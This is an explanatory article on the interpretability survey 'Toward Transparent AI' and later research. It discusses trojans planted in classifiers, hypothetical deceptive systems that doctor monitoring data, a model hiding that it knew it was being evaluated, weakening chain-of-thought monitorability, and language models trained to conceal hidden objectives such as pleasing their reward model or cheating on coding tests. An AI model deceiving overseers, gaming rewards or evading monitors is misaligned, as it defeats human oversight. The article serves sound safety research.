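# "Toward Transparent AI": Räuker and co-authors on interpretability as a safety tool and on the field's failings

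## What is "Toward Transparent AI", and who wrote it?

*Toward Transparent AI* is a survey of research on interpreting neural networks, by Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023). A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by hand, so its developers can see what it does without knowing how. The survey covers more than 300 works on techniques for finding out, and sorts them by the part of the network each technique helps to explain. It closes with criticisms of the field and proposals for future work. The authors wrote it for AI researchers in general, with the safety of AI systems as their main concern.

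They first posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in July 2022. The conference version appeared at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), held in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 8–10 February 2023. They kept revising the online text until August 2023, when it reached version 6, and the tone of their verdict on the field changed as they did. Ho worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Casper and Hadfield-Menell were at MIT, and Casper later wrote a series of essays on the same theme.

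The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays for work on AI risk and other long-run dangers, supported the lead author, Tilman Räuker, during the survey. His dblp bibliography page (*Tilman Räuker*, January 2025) lists only the survey and three later works, all about mazes. One is a software library that generates mazes. The other two are *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies, Räuker and colleagues, 2023) and *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). In both, the researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to solve mazes and then looked inside them for a map. Max Räuker, who surveyed AI governance experts at the think tank Rethink Priorities and now works at LawAI (LawAI, *Max Räuker*), is not one of the survey's authors.

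### Weights, neurons and representations

Take a network that labels photographs. A photograph enters it as a long list of numbers, which describe the colour of each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer consists of many small units of calculation, the neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a simple function:

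activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that the network also learns. The function f often just replaces negative sums with zero. Its output, the *activation*, goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the millions or billions of weights until the final layer gives the right labels. After that, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each new photograph.

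If a layer has 512 neurons, each photograph produces 512 activations in it. Those numbers are the layer's *internal representation* of the photograph. They can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, which researchers call latent space. Photographs that the network treats alike tend to be close together in this space, and a direction in it may correspond to something a person would recognise, such as how furry the subject is.

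### What counts as interpretability

Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms people can understand. The definition is broad enough to include a shaded map of the pixels that most affected how an image was labeled, and a chatbot's account of its own reasoning if that account describes what the system actually computed.

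The survey covers a narrower class, *inner* interpretability, which consists of methods that explain a network's internal parts rather than its data, inputs, outputs or overall behaviour. The pixel map falls outside this class because it explains the input. The authors chose inner methods because they are popular and have some uses that other methods lack, namely understanding a network's mechanisms, editing the network by hand, and reverse engineering the solution it has learned. They say they do not consider these methods more valuable than the rest. The most ambitious version of inner interpretability is *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network's internal parts carry out. One concrete version of that goal is to translate the network into pseudocode, a plain-language sketch of a program that a person could read.

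The boundary around inner methods is not very sharp. The survey's taxonomy includes networks that learn to explain their own decisions, though the explanation is itself an output. It also includes training procedures that don't explain anything themselves but make the network easier to study.

### The taxonomy

The taxonomy sorts methods by whether they target weights, single neurons, subnetworks (groups of connected neurons) or representations. It also separates *intrinsic* methods, which shape the network during training to make it easier to understand, from *post hoc* methods, which researchers apply after training. Researchers could combine almost any intrinsic method with almost any post hoc one, though the authors found that few people had studied such pairs. The survey also has separate subsections on hazards, which are features of networks that can waste a researcher's time or lead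 to a wrong explanation.

| Target | Intrinsic methods | Post hoc methods | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning | Weight masking | Weights that do not matter |
| Neurons | Continual learning | Strongest examples from a dataset; feature synthesis; ablation; gradient-based attribution | Neurons that respond to unrelated things; neurons that do not matter |
| Subnetworks | Sparsity; modularity | Partitioning into modules; circuits analysis | |
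| Representations | Self-explaining models; adversarial training; disentanglement; token and attention analysis | Token and attention analysis; concept vectors; probing; comparison between networks | |

Weight masking is one method aimed at weights. The researcher freezes a trained network and attaches an on/off switch to each weight. An optimisation procedure then turns off as many weights as it can while the network keeps one chosen ability, such as telling dogs from cats. The remaining weights are enough for that ability. The researcher can repeat this for a second ability to learn whether the two share any weights.

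Continual learning is the problem of training a network on one task after another without the later tasks erasing what it learned from the earlier ones. Some solutions reserve particular weights or neurons for particular tasks, so a researcher knows from the start, at least roughly, what each reserved weight or neuron is for.

### Does this neuron detect dogs?

To see how most post hoc methods for single neurons work, suppose a researcher suspects that one neuron in the photograph classifier detects dogs.

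The easiest check is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and rank them by how strongly each one activates the neuron. If the top fifty all show dogs, that supports the suspicion, but the result depends on which photographs are in the collection. The neuron may instead respond to grass if most of the dogs stand on lawns, or to fur if the collection has few other furry animals.

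Feature synthesis generates a new image instead of relying on the collection. The researcher starts with random noise and computes whether a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the neuron's activation. A program then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats this many times. The result is a picture, often a strange one, of whatever activates the neuron most. Snouts and floppy ears would support the dog hypothesis, while a plain field of fur would count against it. The method's weakness is that a person has to interpret the picture. Räuker and colleagues regard "this looks like X" as a poor basis for concluding that a neuron detects X, because it treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. They prefer a prediction that could fail, such as that the neuron will activate more reliably on new photographs with dogs than on those without.

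Both checks test what activates the neuron, not whether the network uses it. To find that out, the researcher can ablate the neuron, which means setting its activation to zero, and test the network again. If accuracy on dogs drops from 90 to 60 per cent while accuracy on everything else stays the same, the network relies on this neuron to recognise dogs. The researcher should also ablate some randomly chosen neurons for comparison, in case any damage to the network would reduce accuracy on dogs first. If accuracy does not change, the result is ambiguous, because the network may not use the neuron, or other neurons may carry the same information and make up for its loss.

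Even if a neuron passes every check, it has been tested only on the photographs used in those checks. Its behavior on other images, such as cartoons of dogs or X-rays, is still unknown.

### Neurons that mislead

The dog example assumed that a neuron responds to only one kind of thing, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs and car wheels. If dogs excite such a neuron slightly more, its top fifty photographs may all show dogs, with the first wheel at rank two hundred. A researcher who stops at fifty will wrongly conclude that the neuron responds only to dogs.

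One likely reason for this is that concepts have to share directions. The authors cite evidence that networks learn many more useful concepts than a layer has independent directions to store them in. Looking for directions in latent space instead of single neurons helps, but it does not solve the problem, because the survey also includes work in which one direction corresponded to unrelated concepts depending on how strong the activation was.

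The other hazard is the *frivolous* neuron, which Casper had studied in earlier work. Frivolous neurons contribute little or nothing that the network needs, either because they can be removed without harm or because they duplicate the work of their neighbours. Weights can also be frivolous, and so are many of the attention heads in transformers, which determine which other pieces of a text the model draws on when processing a given piece. A researcher could spend a week correctly explaining a neuron that has no effect on the network's output. However, engineers can compress a network that has many frivolous parts, which leaves less to explain. A set of redundant neurons may also be easier to understand as a single module.

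### Circuits, one subsection of 21

A *circuit* is a small set of connected neurons and weights that together perform one identifiable task. In an image network, for example, neurons that respond to short edges at different angles might feed a neuron that responds to curves, and the weights between them would show how the edges combine. Circuits are the natural unit of study in mechanistic interpretability because they show how a network computes something, not just what a single neuron responds to.

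Circuits had a large following among AI safety researchers when the survey came out, partly because of influential work in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. Räuker and colleagues thought the attention disproportionate, and observed that only one of the 21 subsections in which they review methods and hazards is about circuits. This argument has limits, because they chose the headings themselves, and a count of headings measures how many kinds of work exist, not how well any of them performs. By their own account, some of the other approaches do worse. Dividing a whole network into modules after training, for example, has had very limited success. Their more specific criticism of circuits analysis is that many of its successes involved toy models and intensive effort from human experts, and that it will probably need automation before it can improve networks in practical use.

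### Reading representations

Researchers use the largest group of methods to study representations. The main tool is the *probe*, a small model that researchers train on a network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries some piece of information. To probe the photograph classifier for dogs, a researcher collects photographs with and without dogs, records the 512 activations each one produces in a chosen layer, and trains a simple model to predict from those activations alone whether a dog is present. If the probe predicts correctly on new photographs, the layer carries that information, even if no single neuron does.

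Probes can give misleading results. A probe may fail because it is too simple to pick up what the layer contains, or it may succeed on information that the network never uses. Because of the second problem, the authors want probing experiments to include strict controls.

Räuker's maze papers have this second problem. Ivanitskiy and colleagues gave a transformer each maze as a shuffled text list of which squares connect, not as a picture. Finding a map of the maze in the network's activations would be a real discovery, but the map could still be a by-product that plays no part in choosing the path. Spies and colleagues, who used mazes of up to seven squares by seven, then asked whether the map has a causal role. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), it does, and the networks could also reason with more map features active at once than occurred in training.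 Mazes this small are the kind of toy task whose dominance Räuker and co-authors regretted in the survey.

Another representation method, *adversarial training*, borrows from computer security. It trains a network on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to make a network fail, so that it learns to resist them. One example is a photograph of a dog with faint pixel changes that cause the network to label it a toaster. Researchers found that feature synthesis also gives better results on networks trained this way. A *trojan* is a flaw that somebody deliberately plants in a network. The network behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a small yellow sticker in the corner of a photograph, and then it misbehaves. Several methods for finding trojans work by synthesising candidate triggers.

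Interpretability researchers have many methods to choose from and need some way to tell which ones work. Other parts of machine learning use a *benchmark*, a shared task with a fixed score for comparing methods. Interpretability had no widely accepted benchmark when the authors wrote, though narrow ones existed. One of these tested measures of how similar two networks' representations are. A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network does and insensitive to changes that don't, and two of the most common measures each failed one of these requirements.

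Probing is also relevant to what the authors call *latent knowledge*, information that a system holds internally but that its answers don't reveal. Their example is a language model that repeats the misconception that bats are blind, even though its internal activity contains the information that they can see.

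## Why does the survey think that looking inside networks could make AI safer?

Developers mostly judge a network by its score on a test set, a collection of examples they kept out of its training. Räuker and colleagues begin their case by arguing that this score is only a proxy for good behaviour in use. After release, the network may be used in situations that differ from those in the test set, or the task itself may reward the wrong solution. Suppose nearly every dog in a collection of photographs stands on a lawn. A classifier that has learned to detect grass will score almost as well on test photographs from that collection as one that has learned to detect dogs, and nobody will notice the problem until the classifier mislabels a dog photographed somewhere else, such as a beach. Even then, the developers will know only that the label was wrong, and will still have to work out which of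 several million weights to change.

A bigger test set helps only with failures that somebody thought to include. "Toward Transparent AI" gives the example of offensive speech. No dataset contains every kind of offensive sentence, and nobody can write a rule that separates them all from harmless ones, but people usually recognise an offensive sentence when they see it. Developers therefore need a tool that searches a model for bad behaviour nobody had thought of and shows the results to a person. Räuker and co-authors think interpretability, unlike test scores, could provide this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a similar point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. Developers can currently find a jailbreak only by trying it, but looking inside the model might let them block jailbreaks systematically.

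The weakest step in the argument is the one from "tests miss flaws" to "look inside". Companies can also look for unknown flaws from outside, by paying people to attack a model or by using another model to attack it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical forum post, argues more generally that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, there is probably a better way to do it without. Räuker and colleagues cite inner methods that found new failures, but they don't answer this objection because they don't compare those methods with outside attacks on the same models. Inner methods have a clearer advantage once someone has found the flaw. An outside attack produces the beach photograph, while the developer can see what to fix from an explanation of the grass detector.

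### What explanations are for

The survey lists fixing bugs as one reason to look inside networks. A developer who understands a failure can redesign the network, fine-tune it on new examples, or train it on the inputs that exposed the flaw. Explanations of failures also show other researchers what to check for and give regulators something concrete to write rules about. When a system does harm, investigators who can explain how it failed can better judge who is responsible.

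Räuker and co-authors also hope to learn from networks. A better basic understanding of how networks learn could lead to better models or better forecasts of AI progress. "Microscope AI" is the idea of studying a high-performing network to learn about its subject. They expect this to be most valuable with systems that outperform people in some field. If a network predicted a disease from scans better than any doctor, for instance, researchers might find that it relies on a sign doctors had overlooked.

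Räuker and co-authors acknowledge that a beneficial AI system must have the right objectives and pursue them effectively, and that interpretability mainly helps with pursuing objectives rather than choosing them.

Räuker and co-authors also worry that insights into how networks work could help somebody build more capable ones. This would make matters worse if capabilities grew faster than people's ability to oversee them. Language models that explain their own reasoning pose a related problem, because they acquire that skill only as a by-product of broad general ability. They recommend improving interpretability without a matching rise in capabilities. But they list "improved models" among the benefits of interpretability, and they offer no way to tell in advance which insights will be safe to publish. They also don't want interpretable networks to perform worse, since developers would then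 drop them for more competitive ones, which makes the goal harder to meet.

### Attacks and explanations

The search for unknown flaws overlaps with research on adversarial robustness, a network's resistance to adversarial examples. Räuker and colleagues describe four links between the two fields. They do not quantify any link's strength or say which links are only correlations, though the evidence varies considerably between them.

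They report that networks that are easier to interpret resist attacks better. Many of the studies behind this claim add a penalty during training:

training loss = L + λ‖∇ₓL‖²

L is the network's error on a photograph x. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how much that error would change if each pixel changed slightly, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. An attacker who adds a faint pattern δ to the photograph changes the error by roughly ∇ₓL · δ, so the attack has little effect when the gradient is small. Researchers also use such gradients to map which pixels influenced a label, so the penalty affects both robustness and the explanation. A study of this design can show that robustness and interpretability occur together, but not that a network resists attacks *because* people can interpret it. It also concerns explanations of inputs, which fall outside the survey's category of inner interpretability.

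The evidence that robust networks are easier to interpret is stronger, because here researchers change the training and then examine the result. Adversarially trained networks give clearer results under feature synthesis, adapt better to new tasks and are better models of the human visual system. A likely reason is that ordinary networks use patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can destroy. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network has to rely on sturdier ones, which people are more likely to recognise. The training therefore causes the improvement, though it may do so through some side effect other than robustness. It can also reduce accuracy, which is the kind of competitive disadvantage Räuker and co-authors want to avoid.

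The other two links are practical uses, so correlation is hardly an issue. Researchers can use an interpretability tool to design an attack. If the tool suggests that a classifier treats grass as a sign of a dog, a researcher can paste grass into a picture of a cat and see whether the label changes. A change would support the tool's explanation. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and a colleague automated these "copy/paste attacks" in 2022. "Toward Transparent AI" also mentions "relaxed" adversarial training, which can search for attacks in a network's internal activations as well as its inputs. A developer could then train against a dangerous internal state without first finding an input that produces it.

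Attacks can also serve as explanations. A pattern that reliably makes a network mistake a dog for a toaster shows what the network relies on when it recognises toasters. Methods that reconstruct the trigger of a trojan work on this principle, and the authors propose testing interpretability tools in general with planted flaws. These successes are real, but they do not show how many flaws the same tools missed.

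### Deception and latent knowledge

The grass detector makes an honest mistake, but the authors see a harder problem in systems that give people false information while holding better information inside. They call a system *deceptive* if it passes false or incomplete information along some channel, for example to a person, despite being able to pass true and complete information. The definition doesn't mention intent, so researchers can apply it without first settling whether a network can intend anything. It is also so broad that an alarm based on it would often go off for harmless behavior, such as a chatbot playing a villain in a story or leaving out details to keep an answer short.

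Latent knowledge makes such deception possible. Besides the model that repeats that bats are blind, *Toward Transparent AI* describes a more sinister case from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2022) by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, in which a system deliberately manipulates the observations that a person uses to monitor it. For example, a security system could show its owner a doctored camera picture of a quiet room after a thief has emptied it. Only the system's internal activity would carry the information that the thief had been there.

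"Toward Transparent AI" describes three difficulties. First, it argues that, by definition, nobody can establish deception or latent knowledge from a model's behaviour in deployment alone. Second, the model may divide up the world differently from people, so somebody would have to translate between its concepts and ours. Third, it is unclear how far people can interpret a system that outperforms them at the task. Looking inside the network offers a way around only the first. By itself it does not solve the other two, which could defeat this approach as easily as one based on behaviour.

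The survey's claim about behaviour is also too strong for its own example, a language model that says bats are blind "in some contexts". If the model answers correctly in others, a tester with no access to the weights can catch the problem by asking the question in twenty different ways and comparing the answers. Conflicting answers don't prove which one reflects the model's knowledge, but they show that something is wrong. For more cunning systems, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has suggested questioning many copies of a model that cannot coordinate their answers. The survey's claim holds for a system that gives the same false answer everywhere. It also does not rule out tests outside deployment, such as a staged opportunity to misbehave. Methods that look inside the network are most needed when a model is consistent enough, or suspicious enough of being tested,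 to pass all of these tests.

### Can a probe find what a model knows?

Räuker and colleagues rely on a single study for evidence that inner methods can reach latent knowledge. They must have added it in a revision, since it appeared five months after the survey's first version. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) note that a model that learns to imitate people will copy their errors, and that a model that learns to please human raters may produce errors the raters can't detect. An ordinary probe for truth has the same weakness because it needs examples that people have already labelled true or false, so the researchers wanted a probe that needs no labels.

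Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They feed both versions to the model and record its internal activations. Because the two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. A simple probe then turns each set of activations into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimise, averaged over all the questions,

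(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything and get a perfect score. The second term gives a pair of 0.5s a penalty of 0.25, but gives 0.9 and 0.1 a penalty of only 0.01. To answer a new question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and read anything above 0.5 as one answer and anything below as the other. The formula does not determine which side means "Yes". In their evaluation, they took whichever assignment scored better, which used a little information from the labels, although they also describe a way to avoid this in principle.

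They tested six language models on ten datasets in which each of the two possible answers was correct half the time, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Accuracy, per cent | Average of five models | T5 | GPT-J | UnifiedQA | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted for bias | 67.2 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 80.4 | 76.3 | 64.3 |
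| CCS, no labels | 71.2 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 82.1 | 78.5 | 62.1 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 86.1 | 79.8 |

It is remarkable that CCS works at all, since its probe is given neither the right answers nor the model's own. But much of the average gain of four points comes from T5. Across the other four models the average gain is less than two points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than the model's own answers. The probe trained with labels does far better in every case, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS failed to extract.

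The experiment closest to deception used prompts that began with a series of wrongly answered questions, to induce the model to continue the pattern. The prompts barely affected most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is consistent with the model representing correct answers internally even when its output was wrong, though the evidence comes from one model and a crude trick. Räuker and colleagues cite the study as an example of probing for "detecting deception", which is generous, because the systems in it had no strategy to conceal anything.

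A deeper problem is that the formula does not refer to truth. It rewards any property that one version of a question has and the other lacks, such as "most people would say this". A probe that had learned popular opinion would satisfy the formula perfectly but wrongly answer that bats are blind, which is the error the method is supposed to avoid. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) locates the weakness in the subtraction step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the final "Yes" or "No", and the method then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, which it may not be. By the end of 2023 the critical literature also included *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*.

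### How much can anyone rely on inner methods?

Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that even if researchers solved these problems and built a good probe for deception, it would not justify great confidence. Nanda used to accept the argument that safety has to rest on looking inside, because a clever deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear but would struggle to fake its own internal processes. Nanda now objects that this argument holds the two approaches to different standards. Everyone knows that outside tests can fail, but inner methods have deep problems too, including that concepts tend to share directions and that the best current tools have built-in errors. These problems would remain even if no model ever tried to hide its thoughts.

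Proving that a network lacks some flaw is especially hard. A researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and it is not obvious how much of the network one would have to understand to rule it out. A reader of the post suggested a way around this: if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations cover about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain.

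By "high reliability" Nanda means perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he concludes that no current line of research will achieve this for systems far more intelligent than people. That is compatible with most of what Räuker and colleagues claim, since they too want a diverse set of techniques. Nanda recommends methods that look inside the network as one layer of defence among several, because their errors may differ from those of outside tests. Suppose an outside monitor misses 10 per cent of deceptive acts and an inner one misses 20 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, only 2 per cent of the acts get past both, but if the inner monitor misses every act that the outside one misses, it adds nothing.

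In 2025 Nanda would probably have made reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, the first layer instead. A commenter on the post doubted that the most dangerous models would keep reasoning in readable text, and events since then have given that doubt some support. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The case for looking inside networks gets stronger if outside methods get worse, even if the methods for looking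 inside don't improve.

Some interpretability techniques have improved, or at least found regular use. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works. A newer approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of a language model. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the pair together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

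Anthropic used the technique to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. This kind of latent knowledge matters a great deal for safety, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. It is also much closer to what Räuker and colleagues had in mind than facts about bats are. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods. This was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly require the description to be faithful, or even readable.

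Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic once aimed to explain networks completely, now puts more weight on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. That work includes translating internal activity into text, and monitors that Anthropic runs in production already use these translations. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

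## What does the survey say is wrong with interpretability research, and has its remedy worked?

In the last version of the survey, finished in August 2023, Räuker and colleagues wrote that engineers rarely used interpretability tools to evaluate networks or build practical applications. They blamed much of this on a lack of direction. Researchers did not agree on what interpretability was for, so they could hardly agree on what counted as a good result.

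### How weak results come to look strong

Many papers treat a hypothesis as a conclusion and stop once a method has produced a plausible explanation. Räuker and co-authors cite studies that easily found counterexamples to such explanations. A developer who wrongly believes that a neuron detects dogs may remove it to fix errors on dogs, and end up with the same errors plus some new ones. Testing an explanation on familiar data is not enough either, because people want interpretability largely for situations that their data does not cover.

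Cherry-picking makes this worse. In an invented example, a method tries to explain 100 neurons and gets 10 right, and the paper shows five of the ten. The reader sees five successes out of five, while the true rate is 10 per cent. If the researchers had drawn five neurons at random instead, the chance of five successes would have been

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 1 in 300,000

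and the chance of no success at all would have been about 58 per cent. Nothing in the paper need be false. But an engineer does not get to choose which neuron causes a failure, and for a typical neuron the method has one chance in ten. Räuker and co-authors therefore want researchers to report average results on randomly chosen tasks, or worst-case results where the stakes are high or somebody may attack the system. They also ask for estimates of uncertainty, for instance from repeated trials or a comparison with a random baseline.

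Another complaint is that researchers often test methods on toy models, which are small networks that do simple tasks such as reading handwritten digits. These networks have few uses, and an engineer can sometimes replace them with a program simple enough to understand directly. The survey's example is the capsule network, in which each group of neurons represents one feature. It reads digits very well and is easier to interpret than the usual image network, but it had not become competitive on ImageNet, the large collection of photographs that served as the field's standard test.

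Dependence on expert labour also makes methods hard to scale. If a specialist needed one day to explain one neuron, a single layer of 512 neurons would take well over a year of working days, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Because the field had no accepted benchmark, nobody could show that a quicker method was as good as a slow one, or that a popular method did not work.

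### Three grades of evidence

Räuker and colleagues rank evaluations by how close they come to practical use. In the weakest kind, a person looks at a method's output and says what it seems to show. A somewhat better kind tests a simple prediction about, for example, a neuron thought to detect dogs, or shows that the method improves some numerical proxy for interpretability. A neuron can pass such a test and still be of no use to an engineer. The best kind shows that the method helps someone design a new attack that works, edit a network so that its behaviour changes as predicted, or reverse-engineer part of a system.

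Even the top grade does not require a comparison with outside methods, so a successful attack shows that a tool was good enough for the job, but not that it was necessary. Later benchmarks that made this comparison produced some of the least favorable results for inner methods.

### A longer list of successes and a harsher verdict

The first version of the survey stressed that the field was maturing. By version 6, thirteen months later, the abstract described the status quo as "largely unproductive", and a new closing passage called for "a paradigm shift toward engineering". Räuker and colleagues had first hoped for a more "safety-focused" field, but now wanted an "application-focused" one.

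Oddly, the survey's evidence of useful work grew over the same revisions. An earlier version cites 12 works as examples of the top grade of evaluation, of which eight designed attacks, two edited networks and two reverse-engineered something. Version 6 cites 20, of which 11 designed attacks, six edited networks and three reverse-engineered something. It also keeps the older remark that a number of techniques "have now proven their worth", just before the passage that calls the field unproductive.

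Both statements can be true. Twenty works out of more than 300 is less than 7 per cent, though the count is rough because the authors offer the 20 only as examples. A technique can also be useful once, to the people who invented it, and then go unused. But the authors never say how much useful output would have been enough, and they want exploratory work to continue even though it may have no immediate use. The revisions seem to reflect a stricter standard more than any decline in the field.

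### What the authors wanted instead

Räuker and co-authors' central proposal, which they credit to earlier work, is to plant a flaw in a network and measure how well a method helps a person find it. Whoever planted the flaw knows the right answer, so a plausible but wrong explanation will fail. Competitions at well-known conferences could then encourage people to improve both the methods and the tests. They had in mind ImageNet, a benchmark whose common score drove rapid progress in image classification during the 2010s. That progress came from several advances used together, which is one reason they want researchers to combine interpretability methods instead of studying each alone.

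Räuker and co-authors also want methods that find failures nobody had foreseen. They want automation to produce more of the explanations, so that people can spend their limited time screening them. Finally, they ask researchers to debug real systems, because those systems affect people and because the work would show which methods are practical.

### Can people find a planted trojan?

Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the survey, helped to put its central proposal into practice. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier by tampering with a small share of its training images, about one in 3,000 for most trojans. A small patch pasted into a picture, such as a smiley face, triggers four of the trojans. A change of style triggers another four, so that the network labels some pictures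 redrawn in the texture of elephant skin as ice cream. Ordinary objects trigger the last four, so that a fork anywhere in a photograph can make the network label it "cicada". The patches worked more than 90 per cent of the time and the ordinary objects only 31 to 43 per cent.

The researchers first tried 16 methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. They gave these methods images that already contained a trigger, which a real investigator would not have. Most still struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

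They then compared nine methods that synthesise pictures or search for them, seven from earlier work and two new. Each method received the wrong label that a trojan produces, and had to generate pictures of whatever might cause it. For each method, 100 people looked at the ten best pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best single method they were right 49 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed blindly, the share k who did recognise it follows from

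k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49, so k ≈ 0.42

No method worked for the style trojans. Pictures of neurons inside the network helped less than pictures of the output neuron for the wrong label, which is a poor result for the kind of method the survey mostly covers. The three best methods all came from Casper's own line of work on adversarial attacks, and he also helped design the test. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods at once gave the highest score, which fits the survey's advice to combine methods, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

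The conference where the survey had appeared held a competition in 2024. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one team beat the 49 per cent record, though the style trojans remained hard to find. Entrants also tried to identify four secret trojans, whose triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four. That is real progress in a year, but both entries relied on comparing the tampered network with a clean one. Somebody investigating a flaw that arose in ordinary training usually has no clean copy.

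Security researchers began running trojan competitions before the survey was published. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), the American standards agency NIST set 27 tasks in one series between 2020 and 2024. In the earliest rounds, entrants mainly had to detect whether a network contained a trojan, which a program can do without giving people any explanation.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

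Researchers have since planted more complicated flaws in language models. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim, to please the system that scored its answers during training, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their tools included the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to separate a model's activations into features that each stand for one thing. This is the strongest kind of evidence by the survey's standards, because the teams did a job that a developer would want done. But the exercise involved only one model and four teams, and people who already know the answer can't repeat it.

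Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a repeatable test. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all, by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it. They taught the behaviour with either documents that describe it or chats that demonstrate it. They trained against confessing with either examples of discreet answers alone or a method that also penalised confessions. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced the human investigators. It examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time.

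With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The three best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, without examining the target's internals. The most successful, at 58.0 per cent, had the target continue pieces of raw text instead of chatting. The five tools that examined the target's internals had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers had trained the target.

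| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of inner tools, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Examples | About 0 |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | Examples and penalties | −3.8 |

A tool can do harm by distracting the investigating agent. One tool altered the target model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered model often admitted to faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The agent also failed to follow up useful evidence. In a model that cheats on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

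Inner tools sometimes helped a great deal. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent, Haiku 4.5, found the behaviour in one run out of 16 with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two outside tools. These scores depend partly on the agent, and a more capable one might make better use of all the tools.

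The results of the best outside tool also call for caution. It has the model continue raw text, which is close to what a model does when it learns from documents, and it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained that way. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and been penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

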